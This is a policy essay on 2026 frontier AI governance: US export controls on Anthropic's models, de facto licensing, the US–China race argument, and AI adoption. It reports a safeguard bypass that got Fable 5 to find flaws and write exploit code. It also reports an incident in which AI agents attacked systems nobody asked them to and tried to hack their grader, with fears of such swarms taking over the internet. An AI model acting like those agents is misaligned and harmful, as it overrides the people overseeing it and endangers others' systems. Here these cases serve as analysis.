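Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary federal process for developers. The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to decide how capable of cyberattack a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure that capability with a classified benchmark. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government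 access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned to pass on fears in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. That draft already contained the disclaimer. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the version Trump signed twelve days later kept the disclaimer and cut the access window from 90 days to 30.

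Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as modest as a federal policy on frontier AI could be. They also warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. That happened ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had heavy safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

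On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model. The department counted giving a foreign person access as a transfer, even if that person was an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

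Officials had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), however, the administration says Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

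Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. The company then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and the case for withdrawing the model was weak. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and the government did not publish its evidence for comparison.

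The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department often sends companies private "is informed" letters telling them that a particular export needs a licence, typically for chips or chip-making machines bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that using such a letter is not new, but that the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

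Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the order. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers raise several difficulties:

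- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that using software over the internet is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.
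- A rule about particular countries is an odd basis for a ban that covers a Canadian as well as a Russian.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

The models became available again in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the requirements if circumstances changed.

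Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for research.

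### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and it shared the partners' names with officials. Sacks publicly objected that the United States was abandoning a winning strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

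Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, regards all this as licensing under another name. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone, because officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can have the model. Nothing compelled OpenAI to agree, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market. Conner made the case again in Lawfare in October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know by then which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a company that joined could share its models with foreign governments.

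Conner's diagnosis also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached it in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane adds that the criminal penalties behind export controls, which run to 20 years in prison, made a voluntary scheme coercive in practice.

In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The same story cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The framework, finished in early August, covers closed models but does not restrict open ones after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer that published Heron's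 weights would therefore be much harder to stop.

Conner's description of June and July is right. Officials halted one release and delayed another, and both companies waited for permission. Two cases in one month are weaker evidence of a permanent system, and because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell how officials have treated later models. The arrangement also lacks features people usually expect of a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which makes it worse for the San Francisco developer than a formal licence. The developer can decline the NSA's invitation, but it can't know beforehand whether the Commerce Department will then send it a letter.

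### Light-touch, state-led, precautionary

"Light-touch" describes American statutes well, but not the executive branch. If Heron earned exactly $500 million, California's maximum fine for a single violation would be 0.2% of its revenue, while the EU could fine a company of the same size 3%. The executive branch, however, took an action against Anthropic that the Commission has the power to take but has not yet taken against a frontier model. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Bradford's account of the American model is more accurate than the label because it always allowed for state intervention over national security.

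The label "state-led" fits China's control over public launches. It fits the earlier stages less well, because developers write their own test questions and the 2023 Measures do not cover internal use. As of December 2026, Chinese law requires less of developers on dangerous capabilities than the EU does. The American government now also helps to choose a model's first users, which makes it harder to reserve the label for China. The Chinese procedure is more open than the American one in one respect, since TC260's pass marks are public and the NSA's benchmark is classified.

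The EU's rules on systemic risk are precautionary in that developers must look for dangers before anyone is harmed. The EU is not fully precautionary, however, because it does not require developers to prove to someone else that a model is safe enough to release. When the standards for high-risk systems ran late, legislators postponed the rules and let the products go ahead. Of the three governments, only China's routinely requires official approval before a chatbot is released, and approval depends mostly on what the chatbot says.

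## The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to a rival

American officials who resist binding rules on AI developers usually give China as the reason. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. Safety measures cost time.
3. The rival will not slow down.
4. So a country that slows down loses the lead, and the advantage with it.

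If the argument is sound, putting capability first is also a safety policy, because the greatest danger is a rival having stronger AI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". David Feith, a former White House official, endorsed that aim in Senate testimony and called the present moment a historic opportunity (Feith, 2026).

AI companies have also promoted the argument, and they profit from it, though that does not make it wrong. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the same argument in an essay against safety regulation.

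### Whether a lead would last

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the best case for the first premise. A company with more chips can run more experiments, which produce better algorithms. AI models now do a growing share of this research, so a better model also helps build its successor. A lead in chips therefore becomes a lead in algorithms, and then a lasting lead in AI. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

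Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. As an example of why a lead matters, Anthropic cites Claude Mythos Preview, its model that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the flaws.

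ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether a short window will decide the competition. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 before the company's paper moved the date to 2028. That objection has weakened since May because AI progress sped up over the summer.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about education and AI, asks which capabilities the leader must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, because factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those other factors.

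Anthropic concedes part of this in its paper, which warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Trump makes the argument without these qualifications, saying that whoever leads "wins". Kahl (2026) rejects Trump's version in *The Myth of the AI Race* because the United States and China are not on the same path to a single finish line.

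The record so far also counts against the premise that a lead can last. American developers have led for years, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of them. Anthropic blames smuggled chips and distillation for this. It may be right, but a lasting lead is still only a forecast of what stricter policy would achieve, since nobody has had one yet.

### How large the lead is

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

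To reach a figure like that, CAISI has to combine benchmarks of very different difficulty. A simple average would mislead, since 90% on an easy benchmark can mean less than 40% on a hard one. CAISI instead adapts item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

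P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so a task that only strong models solve is rated as hard, and a model that solves hard tasks is rated as able. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

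Every 200 points on the published scale triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The gap in months comes from release dates. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

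The single scale hides how uneven the gap is:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar visual puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
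| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

A mathematician would hardly notice that DeepSeek's model was behind, while a security team would notice at once.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap is smaller. The company wrote in its technical report that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. By CAISI's reading, the benchmark results DeepSeek chose to publish make the gap look smaller still, putting V4 level with American models only two months old.

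CAISI's figure is the better one for overall capability. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them use non-public tasks, which a developer cannot easily train on. CAISI does belong to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and one of the CFR fellows reads the gap as evidence that those controls work. But the two estimates, six months and eight months, are close, and the CFR fellows themselves use seven.

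Since then the size of the American lead has become less clear. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The same story cites Stanford University's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, still put the lead at six to nine months. In November, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max had mixed results against Claude Opus 5.5, which is not Anthropic's strongest model. These comparisons also leave out models that laboratories in either country have built but not released.

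The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the length of tasks that the best models can finish doubles every eight months. A country eight months behind has models that can finish tasks half as long. If progress speeds up and the length doubles every four months, then with the same lag its models can finish tasks only a quarter as long.

### What safety measures cost

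Some safety work takes time. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months of testing releases it three months late, and its researchers may have to wait before they can use that model to build the next one. Amodei thinks slowing down could allow "even an extra year or two" for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. CAISI puts the American lead at eight months, so if American developers paused for a year while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Americans would end up four months behind.

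That calculation probably overstates how much of its lead America would lose by pausing. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, a pause in America would also deprive them of newer models to copy. They would still close much of the gap, but they would find it harder to overtake American developers than to catch up with them.

Many measures also take far less time than a pause. Outside evaluators can work inside a company while training continues, and publishing a safety framework delays nothing. Poor safeguards can also cause delays, as Anthropic found when the government's response to a reported bypass kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. A country with an eight-month lead could spend two months on safety and still be ahead, so the choice is not all or nothing, contrary to the race argument.

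Anthropic uses the same arithmetic to argue for a larger lead. Its paper says that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments afraid to regulate, so a lead would give them room to act safely. This is the most persuasive link between capability and safety in the argument, but it works only if somebody eventually gives up some of the lead to improve safety. A government that considers every month of its lead too valuable to lose will never do so.

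### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed using some of the lead to slow AI development, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

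The proposal does not call for a halt to training. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
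3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that companies should not police themselves. This is a reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, instead restated the race argument and praised Trump's instincts.

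Beijing objected to the measures against China that Amodei had attached to the plan. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing the frontier worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only harm global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

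Guo did not say whether China would slow down under a fairer offer. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in one country's advantage. A day after Guo spoke, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation.

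The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 13 September, when reporters asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He favoured some "guardrails" but said the warnings came from "very negative forces" describing things that would not happen. At the end of the month, he gathered the heads of the AI companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

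Bessent's reason for not slowing down depends on what China would do, so a credible Chinese offer to slow down too would remove it. Trump's reason would still apply, because someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary has no reason to slow down even if China does.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met twice that autumn, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Meeting | Announced on AI | Left open |
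|---|---|---|
| Washington | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| Shenzhen | More cooperation on AI; "minimum guardrails" | What the guardrails are; the dispute over chips |

The Washington outcomes come from a White House fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and to hold the next meeting of the dialogue by November. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't make developers less likely to lose control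 of an agent.

According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling what it means. Bessent said they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

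Neither meeting produced an announced limit on training, computing power or model releases. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that on the day of the meeting Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

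The meetings weaken the claim that China will not discuss AI risks at all. Beforehand, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the two leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. Xi came close to this when he said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. It is still unknown whether Chinese developers would accept a slower pace, because the US government has not publicly offered them a deal under which both sides slow down.

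### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The White House now uses the term for AI in general, so an official statement about "SI" is weak evidence that a government is trying to build such a system.

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build general AI or something beyond it. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a starting point and the goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described general AI as the company's aim. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese executives who say a shortage of chips is a chief obstacle to better models. American officials also assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips.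 If they are right, DeepSeek took a large risk, which suggests that it is not content with second-best models.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about the Chinese government. Analysts at JPMorganChase conclude that Washington is betting on the most advanced models, while Beijing is betting on deployment at scale, through cheap, "good enough" open models and exports of Chinese technology. China's official targets are for adopting AI across the economy, and none of the Chinese policy documents discussed so far sets a date for superintelligence.

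But the emphasis on deployment is ambiguous, because a government that wanted superintelligence and could not get enough chips would also promote cheap models and wide use, at least until it got them. The safest reading is that several Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier with the state's help, but that the state has not clearly made superintelligence a national goal.

The race argument does not depend on China seeking superintelligence, though its critics suppose it does. A developer interested only in factory software would still overtake a country that stopped for long enough. China's aims matter more for the chances of a deal not to build superintelligence. A government that mainly wants useful AI would give up little by agreeing, while one that secretly wanted superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat.

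### When mutual restraint is stable

A simple game shows how much the argument depends on the danger of racing. Suppose the United States and China each choose either restraint or racing. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
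| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States does better by racing (a payoff of 5 rather than 3). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (1 rather than 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the race argument is correct in it. Mutual restraint is unstable because each side gains by abandoning it.

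The table assumes that racing endangers nobody except the loser. Now suppose that whenever at least one country races, there is a chance of an accident or a loss of control that hurts both. Let *d* be the average harm that each can expect from this, and subtract it from every cell in which somebody races. With *d* = 3, the table becomes:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
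| **United States races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States now does better by doing the same (3 against 2), so mutual restraint has become stable. This holds whenever *d* is greater than 2, the extra gain from racing alone in the first table. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to race still loses less by racing (−2 against −3). Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause can then become self-fulfilling if officials in both capitals believe their rival won't pause.

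How much a country must trust its rival before holding back also depends on *d*. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 1/(*d* − 1). That chance must be above one half when *d* = 3, but only above one fifth when *d* = 6.

Inspections can make a government more confident that its rival is complying with an agreement to slow down. They also reduce the benefit of cheating, since a rival that detects a breach early can start racing again. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys verification methods. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cap on the power capacity of new data centres, on the theory that self-improving AI will need enormous amounts of extra computing. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could check such a cap fairly easily. The cap would do much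 less to limit progress from better algorithms running on chips that both countries already have.

The symmetrical table leaves out the American lead. If both countries slow down while the United States keeps its lead and its chip controls, China gains less from restraint. If that gain is 1 instead of 3, *d* must exceed 4 before China prefers restraint to racing alone. Combining pacing with export controls, as Amodei proposes, therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even if the controls are justified on other grounds. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) keeps this combination and asks Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei also welcomes the incident channel, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

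China Books Review's *Before parity* takes a middle position and recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" while the United States is still ahead. This makes practical sense because the leader has something to offer, but China may prefer to wait until it catches up and can ask for better terms.

Most of the public dispute is about the third premise, whether China would slow down, but the argument depends mainly on the size of *d*, the danger that racing creates for the winner as well as the loser. Trump's remarks imply that *d* is close to zero, and on that view a slowdown makes no sense even if China agrees to one. Amodei thinks *d* is large and growing. If Amodei is right, China's leaders have a selfish reason to accept limits, and the remaining problem, checking that both sides keep to them, is hard but more ordinary.

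### Europe's fear of falling behind

Neither table has a row for Europe, because no European developer is close enough to the frontier for its restraint to change the outcome. Europeans would share the harm from a disaster but get little of the prize, so by the game's logic they should favour restraint more strongly than either player.

European leaders have mostly worried about catching up. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would try to raise €200 billion for AI investment. That July more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, and in September Draghi called for a pause in the act's rules for high-risk systems. Legislators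 said they postponed those rules because standards were late, but the postponement followed a year of such warnings.

This argument differs from the American one because Draghi and the chief executives fear lost growth and dependence on foreign suppliers more than a Chinese superintelligence. The dependence is real, as European customers learned when they lost access to Fable 5 in June, but weaker rules would not necessarily end it. Relaxing the AI Act would help Mistral, but it would also help American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and it would not supply the chips or capital that European developers lack.

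Europe influences the race most through hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Anthropic's paper lists China's lack of them among the main reasons its chipmakers cannot catch up. The Dutch government has refused to license their export to China, which has done more to preserve the American lead than any European rule on AI models has done to reduce it.

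## Adoption as the goal: how much work AI does in the economy

Proponents of the race argument rank countries by their best models. The ranking can change if countries are compared by operational output, the amount of useful work AI does once people deploy it. An excellent model that only a few hundred researchers can use may do less for an economy this year than a mediocre one that answers the phone in every clinic.

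No country publishes a figure for how much work AI does in its economy. Statisticians count users instead, which is a poor substitute because a lawyer who used a chatbot once to find a synonym counts the same as one who uses it to draft every contract.

### Ding's diffusion theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the best-known argument for caring about adoption. Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which almost every part of an economy can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explains that one country can hardly keep all the innovations in such a technology to itself. Its rivals will have the technology too, so the advantage goes to the country whose businesses use it most widely, because their productivity rises and long-term growth follows.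 Wide use depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on producing a few great inventors.

Ding contrasts this with the "leading sector" theory, on which a country rises by monopolising innovation in a fast-growing industry. Japan's experience is a warning against relying on a leading sector. In the late twentieth century its electronics makers matched American productivity growth, but other Japanese industries that used computers fell far behind their American counterparts, and the economy stalled.

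Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) applies the theory to China, whose policies appear to follow it. Ding is less optimistic about China. Ding argues that central direction can build high-speed railways, but a general-purpose technology reaches small businesses through markets, and the more China relies on Party-led development, the worse it will do at adopting AI. In the book, Ding judged the United States better placed to train the necessary engineers. Ding also thinks Washington makes the leading-sector mistake when it uses chip controls to try to stop innovations from leaking to China.

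The main objection is that AI might benefit its developer first. Unlike electricity, an AI system that can do research can help build its successor, and its developer can use it for that immediately, without waiting for other firms to reorganise.

The disagreement depends on how much the best model improves and how much of that improvement other countries can copy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best model raises the output of a business that uses it by 10%, and an older model raises it by 8%. Country A has the best model and 40% of its businesses use it, so its economy gains 4%. Country B has the older model and 70% of its businesses use it, so its economy gains 5.6%, more than A's, as Ding's theory predicts. Now suppose A's laboratory uses its model to speed up research, and a year later A's model raises users' output by 20% while B's raises it by 10%. With adoption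 unchanged, A gains 8% and B gains 7%. But if B can copy most of the improvement, so that its model raises output by 18%, B gains 12.6%.

So the objection holds only if the inventor can keep its lead. China's short lag so far supports Ding's argument, though a lag of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. *Differentiated strategies for governing AI*, from the research arm of the Spanish bank CaixaBank, leaves the question open and warns that betting on either outcome alone could be a serious mistake.

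### The AI+ initiative

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its main AI adoption policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), on 26 August 2025. The "+" stands for the sector AI is added to, such as manufacturing or healthcare. The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It aims for the adoption rate of applications such as smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

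Both percentages refer to the spread of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". The devices include internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The State Council did not say whether the figure is a share of people, firms or devices. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, interpreted it as the adoption rate of AI applications in the six fields. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases AI Plus Policy*, interpreted it to mean that such products would become daily necessities for over 70% of people.

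Lin's reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which lists integration with the six fields and the 70% rate as separate aims. It is also unclear what 70% adoption in "global cooperation" would mean. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that there is no guidance on how to measure adoption. If adoption were counted generously, China could get most of the way to 70% as people replaced their old phones, whether or not the new phones did any useful work.

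The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the initiative. Other ministries and local governments must adapt it to their own sectors and regions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for instance, runs a programme of model "lighthouse" factories. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this kind of policy "call-and-response", in which the leadership signals a priority and officials compete to act on it, hoping for promotion. After the national AI plan of 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund. Many such projects waste money, but Sheehan watched two earlier campaigns closely and believes they sped up the development of the industries they targeted.

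Sheehan doubts that the method will work as well this time. Government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, so many local officials have little to spend. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. AI is also harder to adopt than the online ordering and mobile payments of the 2010s, because a factory has to reorganise its work around it. But the richest cities still have money, and officials can help at little cost by releasing data or permitting experiments.

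The threat to jobs is another obstacle to adoption. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption could bring great growth and social unrest. The State Council appears to see the danger, since it told officials to assess the risks to employment. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against robotaxis.

China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Chinese industrial firms using AI or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to the market researcher IDC. The State Council's plan cannot have caused this rise, because the NDRC was already citing the 47.5% figure on 29 August 2025, three days after the plan came out. However, the government had been promoting "AI Plus" since 2024.

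A fivefold jump within a year also raises doubts about what counted as use. AI reached more than 70% of business tasks at the lighthouse factories in 2025, but officials pick those factories as showcases. Sheehan quotes an assessment that describes the rush by state firms and local governments to install DeepSeek's models as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

The initiative is still good evidence of official priorities. Sheehan notes that the plan does not cite artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the driver of change. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AGI once, as something to explore, according to Green European Journal. This supports the view that Beijing puts adoption first, though China could have a secret programme that its public plans omit.

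### American capital and European support programmes

American policy leaves adoption mostly to companies. CaixaBank Research describes large technology platforms as the natural channel for bringing AI to American businesses and consumers, while the government removes barriers, supports infrastructure and buys AI itself, especially for defence. The money goes first into models and the computers that run them. From January to early September 2025, investors put about $100 billion into AI companies outside China and $5.7 billion into those in China, according to figures Sheehan collected.

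The EU, like China, has public programmes to promote AI adoption. Its Apply AI Strategy of 2025 aims to speed up the use of AI, particularly in small firms and public bodies, and funds advice hubs and places to test products. CaixaBank Research thinks adoption is held back by a fragmented internal market, high energy prices, a shortage of skills, and compliance costs that weigh most on small firms. Small firms have less revenue over which to spread legal fees.

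| | Share of world AI computing capacity | Share of people using generative AI | Who the survey counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About two-thirds | 54.6% (2025) | Working-age adults |
| China | About 20% | 42.8% (December 2025) | Whole population; use in the past six months |
| European Union | About 5% | 32.7% (2025) | People aged 16 to 74 |

CaixaBank Research estimated the computing shares from data collected by the research group Epoch AI. These estimates do not show exactly what each country's developers can use. Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the AI conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

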